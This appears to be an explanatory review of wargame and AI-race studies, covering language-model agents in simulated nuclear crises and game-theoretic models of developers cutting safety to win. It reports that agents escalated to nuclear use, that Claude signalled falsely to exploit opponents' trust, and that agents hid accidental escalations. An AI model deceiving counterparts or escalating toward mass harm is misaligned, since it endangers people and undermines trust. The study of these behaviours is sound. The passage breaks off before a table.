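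At least one side made nuclear threats in every game. Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games, which he defines as any action at 450 or above on this ladder. That range also includes a threat against cities (850) and a final warning (950), so the figure may include games in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon. Claude peaked at exactly 850 in 10 of its 14 games and never went higher. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out nuclear war, on the fourth turn of one game.

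Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's play the most. Nine games had only a 40-turn limit, and twelve had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models, and the median of its highest action in each game was 175, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, it won six of eight games and the median rose to 900, between the threat against cities and the final warning. Claude's median stayed at about 850, but it won all six of its games without a deadline and two of six with one.

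In one game, GPT-5.2 and Claude competed for mineral deposits that would all go to whichever side held more territory at the end of turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn, so it fired a tactical nuclear weapon and won. In its reasoning, it weighed the danger of retaliation against "certain strategic defeat". The rules gave it much more reason to avoid defeat than to avoid retaliation, because Claude had no turn left in which to retaliate.

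### What the simulation rewards

In Payne's game, the side that takes the more escalatory action each turn gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A large enough territorial lead wins outright, and if the game reaches a deadline, the side with more territory wins. Fighting wears down both sides' forces, but only territory decides the winner. One side's gain is always the other's loss, so the game offers no joint reward for restraint. This makes it less a security dilemma than a contest that rewards escalation, so high escalation doesn't show that fear has trapped two players who would both have preferred peace.

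Payne finds it remarkable that in 21 games no agent chose any of the eight accommodating options, which range from a symbolic concession to surrender. The mildest action any agent took was returning to starting positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. He suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

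The simplest explanation for why the agents never conceded is that a concession loses ground under the rules. The prompts also discouraged concessions. In the alliance scenario, for example, the agents read that backing down would make allies defect, and in the power-transition scenarios the established power read that it would bring challenges around the world. A human player who followed these instructions might never have conceded either.

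Payne's comparison of games with and without deadlines has a related weakness, which he acknowledges: the scenarios with deadlines also had more alarming stories. In one, the prompt warned that the side that struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. In another, it described a plot to overthrow the government and added that "all options must be considered", including nuclear ones. The games without deadlines were about alliances and shifts in power.

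Payne remarks that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, when the program did not enforce the deadline. This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, but he gives no figures for those rounds. The deadline probably mattered, since GPT-5.2 referred to it at the decisive moments, but the size of its effect is unknown.

Accidents also escalate the simulated crises. Whenever an agent chooses a nuclear-level action, the program has a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher, never a lower one. Only the agent whose action changed learns that it was an accident. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times by accident, after choosing 950 in one game and 725 in the other.

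The prompt invited the agents to consider telling their opponents about these accidents, but none ever said plainly that an escalation had been unintended. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Real governments have often made the same mistake, but the agents would have lost nothing by sending an honest message, whether or not the other side believed it.

### Deception and character

Payne also finds that the models deceive one another strategically. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation. At middle levels, 70 per cent of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced, and near the top 60 per cent were. He concludes that Claude built up trust when little was at stake and exploited it later.

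His measure may exaggerate the change. An action counts as a match if it falls within 50 points of the signal. Conventional options are about 10 points apart, so an agent can miss by several steps and still match. Most nuclear options are at least 75 points apart, so missing by one step usually counts as a mismatch. This uneven spacing can't explain why Claude's mismatches in the upper range were nearly all in the aggressive direction. But the opponent sees the signal only after the turn, so a false signal can mislead it only by changing what it expects next time.

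Payne describes Gemini as a "madman" that cultivated a reputation for being unpredictable. The prompt for one of the two countries gave its leader this same character, including an "intuitive with bravado" style, and Gemini repeated that phrase when it described its own strategy. Claude also wrote about its unpredictable reputation when it played that country. Payne replies that each model played both countries and kept its own style in each, which partly answers the objection that the character came from the prompt.

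The best evidence that the outcome depends on which models are playing comes from the alliance scenario, which several pairs played under the same rules. Claude and Gemini reached the threat against cities in a 16-turn game. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons, even as one side slowly lost territory. Each of these results comes from a single game, so a repeat might go differently.

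Two studies also cast doubt on whether a model has a fixed character. In Chupilkin's game, Sonnet was the most peaceful of the four models and GPT-5 the most warlike. In Payne's games without deadlines, Claude Sonnet 4 escalated relentlessly and GPT-5.2 held back until it lost. The versions of the models may differ, so this isn't an exact reversal. Still, Chupilkin's results would have been a poor guide to choosing a "safe" model for Payne's games.

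### The same crisis in different words

A fairer test of wording changes only the description of the crisis. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) does this with the dispute over Greenland, which the United States wants to acquire from Denmark. Eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in 3,604 games. All eight escalated more when the prompt focused on possible American coercion, and that framing also halved the chance of a peaceful settlement. Prompts about international law and self-determination brought escalation back almost to its original level in the English-language games.

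Every model moved in the same direction, which is good evidence that the description of a crisis affects what agents do in it. This makes it more likely that Payne's alarming scenarios contributed to his results.

However, a prompt about coercion changes the tone and also gives every player a reason to think that force is likely. In the Baliga and Sjöström model, even a small rise in that risk can make a peaceful government arm. A careful human player would also have reacted to this information. To isolate the effect of wording, an experimenter would need two prompts with the same facts, one calm and one alarming.

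Adl and Williams also estimate how much weight each model gives to its own gain, reciprocity, equality, norms and keeping its commitments, by finding the preferences that best explain its choices. The models from Chinese companies differed from the Western ones in how they weighed power. These estimates are only as good as the assumed game, and a model that misread the rules would seem to have unusual preferences. The budget ran out before the full simulation was complete, and Adl and Williams treat their comparisons between languages as exploratory.

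### Experts in the same crisis

The studies by Rivera and colleagues, Chupilkin, and Payne had no human players, so their results can't show whether people would have escalated just as much. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues made that comparison in an older study, *Human vs. Machine* (2024). They recruited 214 people with experience in the armed forces, government, intelligence or academic research and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the American president in a fictional confrontation near Taiwan, where Chinese militia boats were harassing an American carrier group.

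The game had two moves. In the first, the teams set the rules for opening fire and decided whether to use a new AI-controlled defence system. In the second, they learned that the system had killed Chinese fishermen, and they chose a response. Lamparth and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o the same briefing and asked each to simulate a whole team, including its discussion. They ran 80 simulated games for each set-up. The people and the models never played each other, and China's actions followed a script.

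Lamparth and colleagues compared how often the experts and the models chose each of 21 possible actions. They found no statistically significant difference on 16 actions for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. This is weak evidence of agreement, because a real difference can be too small to detect with 48 human teams. Still, the more capable models matched the experts on fewer actions.

The models were more cautious than the experts on some choices but not on others. All three were more likely to take the cautious option of holding fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing than the experts to let the AI system select targets while a person decided whether to shoot. After the fishermen's deaths, all three models chose to increase domestic weapons production more often than the experts did.

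Payne summarises this study as showing that language models were "significantly more aggressive than human participants". The study's abstract says only that the models' responses can be more aggressive, and the results depended on the model and the method. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 became more aggressive when they simulated a discussion before deciding, which brought them closer to the experts. GPT-4o tended to become more aggressive than the experts as the discussions grew longer.

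The measure of aggressiveness is also rough. It is the number of aggressive actions minus the number of de-escalatory ones. In the second move, gathering intelligence and deterring an attack both count as aggressive, and only diplomacy and economic incentives count as de-escalatory. Lamparth and colleagues call the classification subjective and use it only to compare players.

On that measure, teams that had shown restraint in the first move often turned aggressive in the second. The rate was 65 per cent for the expert teams, 73 per cent for GPT-4's, 85 per cent for GPT-3.5's and 86 per cent for GPT-4o's. The experts, like the models, often reacted strongly to a crisis, and GPT-4's rate was fairly close to theirs.

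The teams differed most clearly in how they reached their decisions. The experts argued among themselves, while the simulated advisers made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt told them to reach agreement through discussion. Lamparth and colleagues also tested teams whose advisers were all described as strict pacifists or all as aggressive sociopaths, and found no significant difference between the two groups' choices.

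## Why a prize for being first cuts safety

A patent race ends when one firm files, unlike an arms race, which can go on for decades without a winner. The firm that comes second may get nothing for its work. Fear of coming second makes firms move sooner than they would without rivals, and one way to do that is to skip precautions.

### Moving before the rival does

Suppose a firm is developing a new machine and will earn 10t − t² million if it launches after t years. Waiting improves the machine but postpones the sales, and earnings peak at 25 million with a launch after five years. A firm with no rivals therefore waits five years.

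Now suppose two firms, A and B, can build the same machine. Whoever launches first still earns 10t − t², and the other earns 9 by following, whatever the year. If B plans to launch after five years, A does better by launching slightly earlier, because it then earns almost 25 instead of 9. B has the same reason to launch before A, so the launch date keeps moving earlier until it reaches one year, when the leader earns 10 − 1 = 9, the same as the follower. Together the firms then earn 18, instead of the 34 they would earn if the first launch came after five years, and customers get a machine with four fewer years of work in it.

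Economists call this preemption. Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) traces the theory to several 1980s papers, including one by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole (1985). Competition brings the launch forward until launching first earns the same as launching second. The reward for second place therefore determines how early the firms launch. They would launch after two years if the follower earned 16, and at once if it earned nothing.

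In a patent race, firms choose how hard to work as well as when to launch. In Glenn Loury's 1979 model, each firm makes a single choice of how much to invest. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, place it among the early models that relate market structure to the speed of research. Extra spending can bring the invention sooner, which benefits customers, but it can also just move the patent from one firm to another. The firm that spends the money counts both as gains. In later models, where firms watch each other's progress, a firm that falls behind may give up or leapfrog the leader.

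Rivalry doesn't always make firms hurry. Helen Weeds found in 2002 that two rival firms may both hold off investing in a technology if its value is uncertain enough. But in these older models a firm can lose only what it invested, while models of AI races add the possibility of a disaster.

### How a close rival makes the leader less safe

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, assume that several teams are competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team's payoff is:

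- 1 if it wins and its AI works safely.
- 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works safely. The letter e stands for enmity, which runs from 0 (the team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).
- 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the best team leads the second-best by D. The leader can work out how much safety it can afford by looking at the race from the rival's side:

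1. To overtake a leader with safety s, the rival has to cut its own safety to just below s − D.
2. If it does, it wins, and its AI works with a probability of about s − D. Its expected payoff is therefore about s − D.
3. If it doesn't, the leader wins and the leader's AI works with probability s. The rival's expected payoff is (1 − e)s.
4. The rival is indifferent when s − D = (1 − e)s, which gives s = D/e.

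If the leader chose a safety level above D/e, the rival would do better by overtaking it. The leader therefore chooses D/e, or 1 if D/e is above 1.

If the leader is ahead by 0.3 and e = 1, its safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. With the same lead and e = 0.5, its safety is 0.6, the chance of disaster is 40 per cent, and the rival's expected payoff is 0.3 whether it overtakes or not. If e is 0.3 or less, the leader takes every precaution. The rival loses in all of these cases, but when e is above 0.3, the possibility of being overtaken is enough to make the leader cut safety.

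Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability and teams that don't know any team's capability. They assume each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means skill matters more than cutting corners. The table shows the overall chance of disaster for e = 1 and μ = 2, calculated from their formulas.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
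|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Here more teams mean more danger. In the first row, cutting safety slightly adds the same amount to a team's chance of winning however many rivals it has. It also risks ruining a victory the team would have had anyway, but this risk shrinks as rivals are added, since with five teams the team would have won only one time in five. Each team's safety level is μ/(en), where n is the number of teams, again capped at 1.

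More teams can also make the race safer if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. With e = 0.5 and μ = 6, the chance of disaster is 2.1 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five.

According to the paper's abstract, danger rises the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. The results only partly support this. It is always safest if no team knows any capabilities, but knowing everyone's can be safer than knowing only one's own. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent when teams know everyone's capability and 78 per cent when they know only their own. When skill matters a lot, knowing only one's own capability is safer, because teams then take serious risks only if all of them happen to be weak, whereas fully informed teams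 do so whenever the top two are close.

These results depend on two assumptions. The first is that each team chooses its safety level only once, so no team can reward a rival for being careful. The second is that when e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A team that expected a disaster to kill its own members would probably have a much lower e, and the model would then predict a safer race.

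### When unsafe development spreads by imitation

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory instead of assuming that developers calculate the best reply to each other. Players copy strategies that earn more and occasionally try one at random, so the more profitable strategies spread over time.

In the basic model, developers race in pairs. A safe developer needs W rounds to finish, and an unsafe one works s times as fast. The first to finish wins a large prize, which the two split if they finish together. An unsafe developer loses everything with probability p.

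Suppose the unsafe method is 1.5 times as fast and the prize is 100. In the time a safe project takes, two safe developers earn 50 each. Two unsafe ones would earn 75 each over the same time if nothing went wrong, since they can move on to the next race sooner. An unsafe developer would earn 150 against a safe one, which would get nothing. If p is 0.6, unsafe developers keep only 40 per cent of these amounts on average:

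| Developer's payoff | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 50 | 0 |
| Developer is unsafe | 60 | 30 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If p rises to 0.7, the bottom row changes to 45 and 22.5, and the game becomes an assurance game. Unsafe development still spreads, because in a population split evenly between the two types, a safe developer earns 25 on average and an unsafe one about 34. Safe developers earn more in such a population only when p is above 0.78.

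When p is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33 per cent here, everyone does better if all develop safely. But safe development spreads only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s), which is 78 per cent. Han and colleagues call the range in between the dilemma zone, because developers there imitate one another and end up with an outcome that is worse for all of them. The zone exists at any speed advantage, and both its limits rise as the unsafe method gets faster.

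Some developers in the model start safe and then copy their rival's previous move, much like tit-for-tat players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They don't change either limit when the race is short, because retaliation comes too late to matter. With a prize of 10,000 and 100 rounds to go, winning is worth 100 a round, far more than the 4 a round that developers share.

If the same race lasts a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 a round. Safe and copying developers then take over even at p = 0.6. Believing that the finish is close can therefore make a race more dangerous.

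Han and colleagues conclude that when p is below 33 per cent, unsafe development is better for everyone and regulation could do harm. But they measure welfare as the developers' average payoff. They report that the results hold if a setback also hurts other participants in the race, but harm to people outside the race could still justify regulation at a much lower p.

### When a catastrophe drops out of the decision

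It seems natural that a large enough catastrophe would frighten everyone into waiting. Tan argues that it may not if the catastrophe would hit both sides equally. In his model, two states can deploy AGI worth V to whoever deploys it first. Deployment costs I and succeeds with probability π. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each state C. If the follower gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

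Leader: πV − (1 − π)C − I

Follower: −(1 − π)C

The expected loss from the catastrophe, (1 − π)C, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. Leading is therefore better whenever V is greater than I/π.

For example, let V be 20, I be 8, π be 0.8 and C be 100. The leader expects 16 − 20 − 8 = −12 and the follower expects −20, so each state would rather lead. If C is 1,000, the leader expects −192 and the follower −200, so leading is still better by 8.

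Leading is worth doing for its own sake only if the leader's payoff is positive, which requires V to be above (I + (1 − π)C)/π. With C at 100, that limit is 35, while states start to preempt each other at 10. Tan calls the range from 10 to 35 the "suicide region", because states deploy there although they expect to lose by it. With C at 1,000, the region stretches from 10 to 260. (The condition that Tan prints for the region's existence doesn't follow from his own two limits. If the winner takes everything, the region exists whenever a catastrophe is possible.)

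The result depends on the assumption, built into both payoffs, that somebody deploys, so a state that waits faces the same probability of catastrophe. If neither state deployed, both would get 0, which is better than −12 or −20. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as given because he is describing a race already under way. He contrasts it with a nuclear standoff, in which the side that waits stays safe and a larger catastrophe does deter a first strike.

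Suppose instead that a state's restraint has some chance q of keeping its rival from deploying too. With C at 100, the expected loss from waiting is 20(1 − q), which is less than the 12 from deploying if q is above 40 per cent. With C at 1,000, waiting is better if q is above 4 per cent. In this case, a larger catastrophe makes restraint easier to justify. Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that made people more afraid of a larger one, would not slow the race by itself, but this holds only if a state's restraint has no effect on what its rival does.

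Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a more hopeful result in a 2025 model for RAND, an American research organisation. As Tan describes it, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI (AGI whose goals conflict with human values) outweighs the advantage of being first. The model covers the decision before a race begins, when each side can still choose whether to accelerate.

Tan also assumes that the chance of success is the same whoever deploys. If each state instead thinks its own AGI would be safer, at least one of them is wrong, but the risk of catastrophe again affects the decision and gives both a reason to deploy sooner. A state that puts its own chance of success at 80 per cent and its rival's at 75 per cent gains an extra 0.05C by going first. With C at 100, it would deploy once V passed 3.75 instead of 10.

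As in the example of the machine, a bigger reward for second place delays the launch. If the follower received a quarter of the prize, preemption would start at 20 instead of 10. With equal shares, it would never start. Tan calculates that, with these numbers, the follower needs about 42 per cent before the states wait as long as a planner who counted both states' losses. A penalty of 2C on a leader whose AGI fails would have the same effect, but the leader would have to post the money beforehand, and Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin.

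### When racing and pacing are both stable

Fudenberg and Koh model two rival firms that respond to each other. Each firm sees the other's progress and can speed up or slow down at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no risk while neither firm's AI is ahead of safety research. Once the more advanced firm's AI passes safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and the risk grows or stays the same as the gap widens.

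A firm can race at full speed or pace itself, which here means keeping its AI level with safety research. The term echoes a call for "pacing the frontier" by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, in September 2026. Three numbers determine what the firms do:

- α is the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own capability.
- β is the rate at which they shrink as its rival's capability grows. It is smaller than α.
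- g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed.

Take α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, and let h be the rate at which disasters arrive if the firms race. (Since the risk changes as they go, h is the constant rate that would have the same effect on their profits.)

Profits grow at a rate of 2 − 1 = 1 when both firms race and at 0.5 when both pace. Racing together adds 0.5 to growth but exposes the firms to the risk h. If h is below 0.5, they race, and firms that start level can't sustain restraint in an equilibrium of this kind.

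If one firm is ahead and its rival will race whatever happens, the leader can slow to the pace of safety research. It then gives up growth of 2 × 0.5 = 1 and avoids the risk until the rival catches up. If h is above 1, slowing down for a while is worth it, so constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. The general limits are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

When h is between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in an assurance game. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with h = 0.9. If time is in years, two firms that start level each expect total discounted profits of 0.40 times their initial annual profit rate if both pace forever, and about 0.345 times that rate if both race. But a firm with a small lead expects only 0.340 times that rate if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, so it races too. Slowing down would be worthwhile if the rival would join it in pacing after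 catching up.

A higher risk favours pacing in this model, whereas the states in Tan's model become no more cautious as the catastrophe grows. The results differ because a leader that slows down here lowers the risk for both firms, and its rival may then slow down too, while a state that waits in Tan's model does not change the risk.

Pacing also has to start early enough. If the leading firm is already far ahead of safety research, waiting for the research to catch up costs too much, so the firm keeps racing. The firms in this model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, but Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

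Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can see its rival's AI only when the rival releases it, some time after building it, either firm can race in private and build a lead before the other notices. Fudenberg and Koh find that no equilibrium sustains pacing when risk is low, that pacing can be sustained despite any delay when risk is high, and that at intermediate risk it can be sustained only if the delay is short. With the numbers above and a constant risk of 0.9, pacing fails once a firm can raise its profits by about 84 per cent before its rival's response reaches the market.

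This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that ignorance was safest. Teams in their model choose a safety level once, so they can use information only to work out how much safety they must give up to win. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond when a rival speeds up, and they need information to do so. Real developers make many decisions over several years, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, although the last decision before a decisive breakthrough might resemble the single choice in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

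### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who want their country to race to AGI usually defend the race as a response to a dangerous rival. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". That year, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to set up a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI.

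Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum divide the argument for racing into four claims: AGI is feasible soon; whoever controls it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else; a country's security depends on who gets that advantage; and some rival is already racing or probably will. If all four are true, racing looks like the dominant strategy.

They object to the second claim on the grounds that a country might need a lead of several AI generations, rather than one, to dominate its rivals. Such a lead is hard to keep, because a rival can steal the leading model, train its own model on the leader's outputs or sabotage the leader's data centres. Advocates of racing can answer that AI may soon speed up AI research, so that a short lead grows quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid growth would also make it harder for the winner to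 control its AI.

The two sides also disagree about how racing affects safety research. Advocates argue that safety researchers need advanced systems to study, and perhaps to help with the research, so slowing AI development would slow their work too. If they are right, Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that safety research advances at a fixed rate makes pacing look better than it is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if development is twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems. They add that technical alignment work, which aims to make AI act as its designers or users intend, addresses only one of several dangers. It would not stop a small group from misusing AGI to seize power, or a losing state from starting a war to prevent its defeat.

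The table in which racing alone ties with mutual restraint is not their final one. They go on to raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation would bring further benefits:

| Country A's payoff | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 5 | 0 |
| A races | 3 | 1 |

This is a true assurance game. If B holds back with probability p, A expects 5p from holding back and 1 + 2p from racing, so holding back is better if p is above one third. But the 5 includes benefits of cooperation that the countries would still have to arrange. If they both held back without an agreement, the payoff might stay at 3, and racing would again be at least as good whatever the rival did.

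The strongest reply from advocates of racing is that the rival will race anyway. If so, most of the danger would exist whatever their own country did, and holding back would only let the rival win the prize. Tan's model makes the same assumption. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race, but they note that human extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival. If the outcome of both countries racing were bad enough, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

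They mainly argue that no one can be certain. A country that races gives its rival a reason to race, so the prediction can be self-fulfilling. In 2025, they argued that no race to AGI had really begun, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. Tan's May 2026 draft describes the United States and China as already racing.

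Fudenberg and Koh mention that the heads of several American AI companies supported Amodei's call to slow down. Such statements don't settle the question, because companies have a reason to make them in either game and lose nothing by making them. A company that slowed down first, to its own visible disadvantage, would give its rivals better evidence.

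## The same AI race played by people and by language models

No race to AGI has finished, so theories about such races can't be tested against a completed one. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han instead turned the race into a short game, paid people to play it, and reported the results in July 2026 in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. A month later, in *Humans Are More Diverse*, Phu-Hoa Pham and colleagues gave the same game to language models. Domingos and Han also co-authored the second study, so it is a continuation of the first rather than an independent check on it.

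Two players each run a company. In every round both choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, and then each sees what the other chose. Safe moves a company forward 1 step and Unsafe moves it 1.5 steps. The round also pays each company an amount that depends on both choices:

| Company's payoff | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Company chooses Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Company chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

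These amounts come from a market worth 4 a round, which the companies share in proportion to their speed. Working safely costs 1. If only one company is Safe, for example, it gets 1/2.5 of the market, or 1.6, and keeps 0.6 after its costs. The formula comes from the evolutionary model by Han and colleagues. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) extended that model to developers who face different numbers of rivals.

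The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it has a one in five chance of ending, so it lasts nine rounds on average and nobody knows which round will be the last. The company with the most steps at the end wins a prize of 100, or the two companies split it if they are tied.

A winner may suffer a setback, which wipes out everything it has earned. The chance of a setback is a fixed maximum (10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner that chose Unsafe in three rounds out of nine has a 20 per cent chance of losing everything. A company that comes second gets no prize but cannot suffer a setback.

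### What each choice is worth

Over nine rounds, two companies that always choose Safe earn 59 each (9 from the rounds and 50 from the prize), and two that always choose Unsafe earn 68 each (18 + 50) if they avoid a setback. The table shows a company's expected earnings at each maximum risk.

| Company's choices | Rival's choices | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
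| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Unsafe once, otherwise Safe | Always Safe | 109.2 | 103.0 | 99.4 |

In the last row, the company earns 8 + 2.4 from the rounds and wins the whole prize by half a step, for a total of 110.4. With a maximum risk of 90 per cent, playing Unsafe in one round of nine brings a 10 per cent chance of a setback, so its expected total is about 99.

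At 10 per cent there is no dilemma, because both companies do better if both always choose Unsafe. The companies would both rather avoid the race only at the two higher levels.

If companies had to pick one method for the whole race, the two higher levels would be assurance games. Against a rival that stays Safe, always choosing Unsafe earns 48.6 or 12.2, depending on the level, while staying Safe earns 59. But a company that can choose again each round can win with a single Unsafe round, at a small risk, which gives its rival a reason to do the same. At the 90 per cent level, each company expects 54 if both choose Unsafe once, but a company that chooses it twice while its rival chooses it once expects 89.

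If both companies could plan all nine rounds in advance, this outbidding would continue until one of them was choosing Unsafe eight times. The other would then earn more by choosing Unsafe seven times and losing (15.6) than by drawing level (13.4). Losing can be the better choice in this game because only winners face setbacks. A real AI disaster might also harm the company that came second, and Domingos and Han list this among the limits of their study.

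Retaliation can stop the outbidding. Domingos and Han compared four rules: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two rules that open with either Safe or Unsafe and then copy the rival's previous move. At 10 and 60 per cent, the only equilibria consist of rules that open with Unsafe. At 90 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both companies to open with Safe and then copy each other. If one company instead opened with Unsafe and then copied its rival, the two would take turns playing Unsafe. That company would win after nine rounds, five of them Unsafe, with a 50 per cent risk of a setback. Its expected payoff would be 57, compared with 59 if it had opened with Safe.

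They also let the four rules spread by imitation. In the main version of this model, players choose Unsafe 99 per cent of the time when the maximum risk is 10 per cent, 98 per cent of the time when it is 60 per cent, and 2 per cent of the time when it is 90 per cent.

### What people did

Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and 340 of them completed the experiment. Each played a company competing against an anonymous stranger for "technological supremacy", with a prize worth £2. Players first had to pass a test on the rules, and 27 people failed it five times and had to leave. To measure appetite for risk, the researchers also had each person choose one of six gambles before the race, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70.

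The researchers preregistered two hypotheses, that people would choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60, and that appetite for risk would affect how people raced. The results supported neither. From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time at both risk levels, and their choice of gamble didn't predict their choices in the race.

Edging ahead with a single Unsafe round is worth almost as much at 90 per cent risk as at 60, which may be one reason why the higher risk made no difference. But people chose Unsafe in more than half of the rounds, often enough that the risk should matter. Two players who each do so in five rounds out of nine expect about 43 points each at 60 per cent and 32 at 90 per cent. The stakes may have been too small, since at 90 per cent each of these players gives up only 27 points, or 54 pence, compared with never choosing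 Unsafe.

Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent version later, after seeing that people did not behave as their original model had predicted. In this version, people chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, which is significantly higher than in the other two versions in a simple comparison of averages. But that comparison treats the two players in a race as independent, although each reacts to the other. The difference is no longer significant in a regression that groups the two players in each race together and adjusts for age, sex, nationality and appetite for risk. The mix of nationalities also differed. About 69 per cent of the players in the 10 per cent version were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version, although nationality by itself didn't predict their choices.

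The human data contain nothing like the fall from 98 to 2 per cent in the evolutionary model. When the researchers let players in the model pick rules at random more often, its predictions came closer to what people did.

### Does falling behind make people less safe?

After finding no support for their main hypotheses, Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. They used a regression to estimate how the state of the race changes a player's odds of choosing Unsafe. The coefficient for the rival having just chosen Unsafe is 0.607, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then do so about 65 per cent of the time. The coefficient for position is −0.296 for each step of lead, so falling one step behind would raise the same player's rate from 50 to about 57 per cent.

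The study's title is based on the position effect, the weaker of the two. Its p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if position had no effect) is only just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The estimate applies only after a round in which both players chose Safe. After a round in which only the player chose Unsafe, the coefficients add up to +0.17, so a leading player is then slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

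A simpler version of the regression, which estimates a single effect of position for all rounds, gives a coefficient of 0.065. This is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and its sign is the opposite of what the theory predicts. In the type of regression that Domingos and Han preregistered, the p-values are 0.064 for position and 0.057 for the rival's last move.

The rival's last move still has better support, because its coefficient is clearly positive in all four versions of the main regression that include it. This fits research on repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where people often play something like tit for tat.

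The effect of position is hard to estimate because players' earlier choices affect their positions. Someone who prefers the Unsafe option gets ahead by choosing it and then keeps choosing it, so it can look as if being ahead makes players reckless. An experimenter could avoid this problem by giving a randomly chosen player a head start.

A player who is well behind has little reason to choose Safe. Unsafe earns 1.4 more than Safe in every round, whatever the rival does, and a company that finishes second loses nothing from the risks it took. Domingos and Han attribute the pattern partly to "fear of falling behind", but a calm player who had worked out the payoffs would follow the same pattern, so even a clear effect of position would not show that people were afraid.

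The experiment also does not show how much competition increased Unsafe play, because its three versions differ only in the risk of a setback and every player had a rival. Some people might choose Unsafe half the time even when playing alone, because they find it more exciting or have misjudged the odds. A version without a rival would test this.

### What the models did

Pham and colleagues compared the human players with seven language models. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself, ten at each maximum risk. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe, the faster and riskier option, in 56 per cent of their decisions. The rate was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73 and 83 per cent for the three Gemini models.

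Everyone faced the same payoffs, so the payoffs can't explain a spread from 17 to 83 per cent. The players also responded differently to risk. The next table gives Unsafe rates in per cent for whole races, but the human figures leave out the first round.

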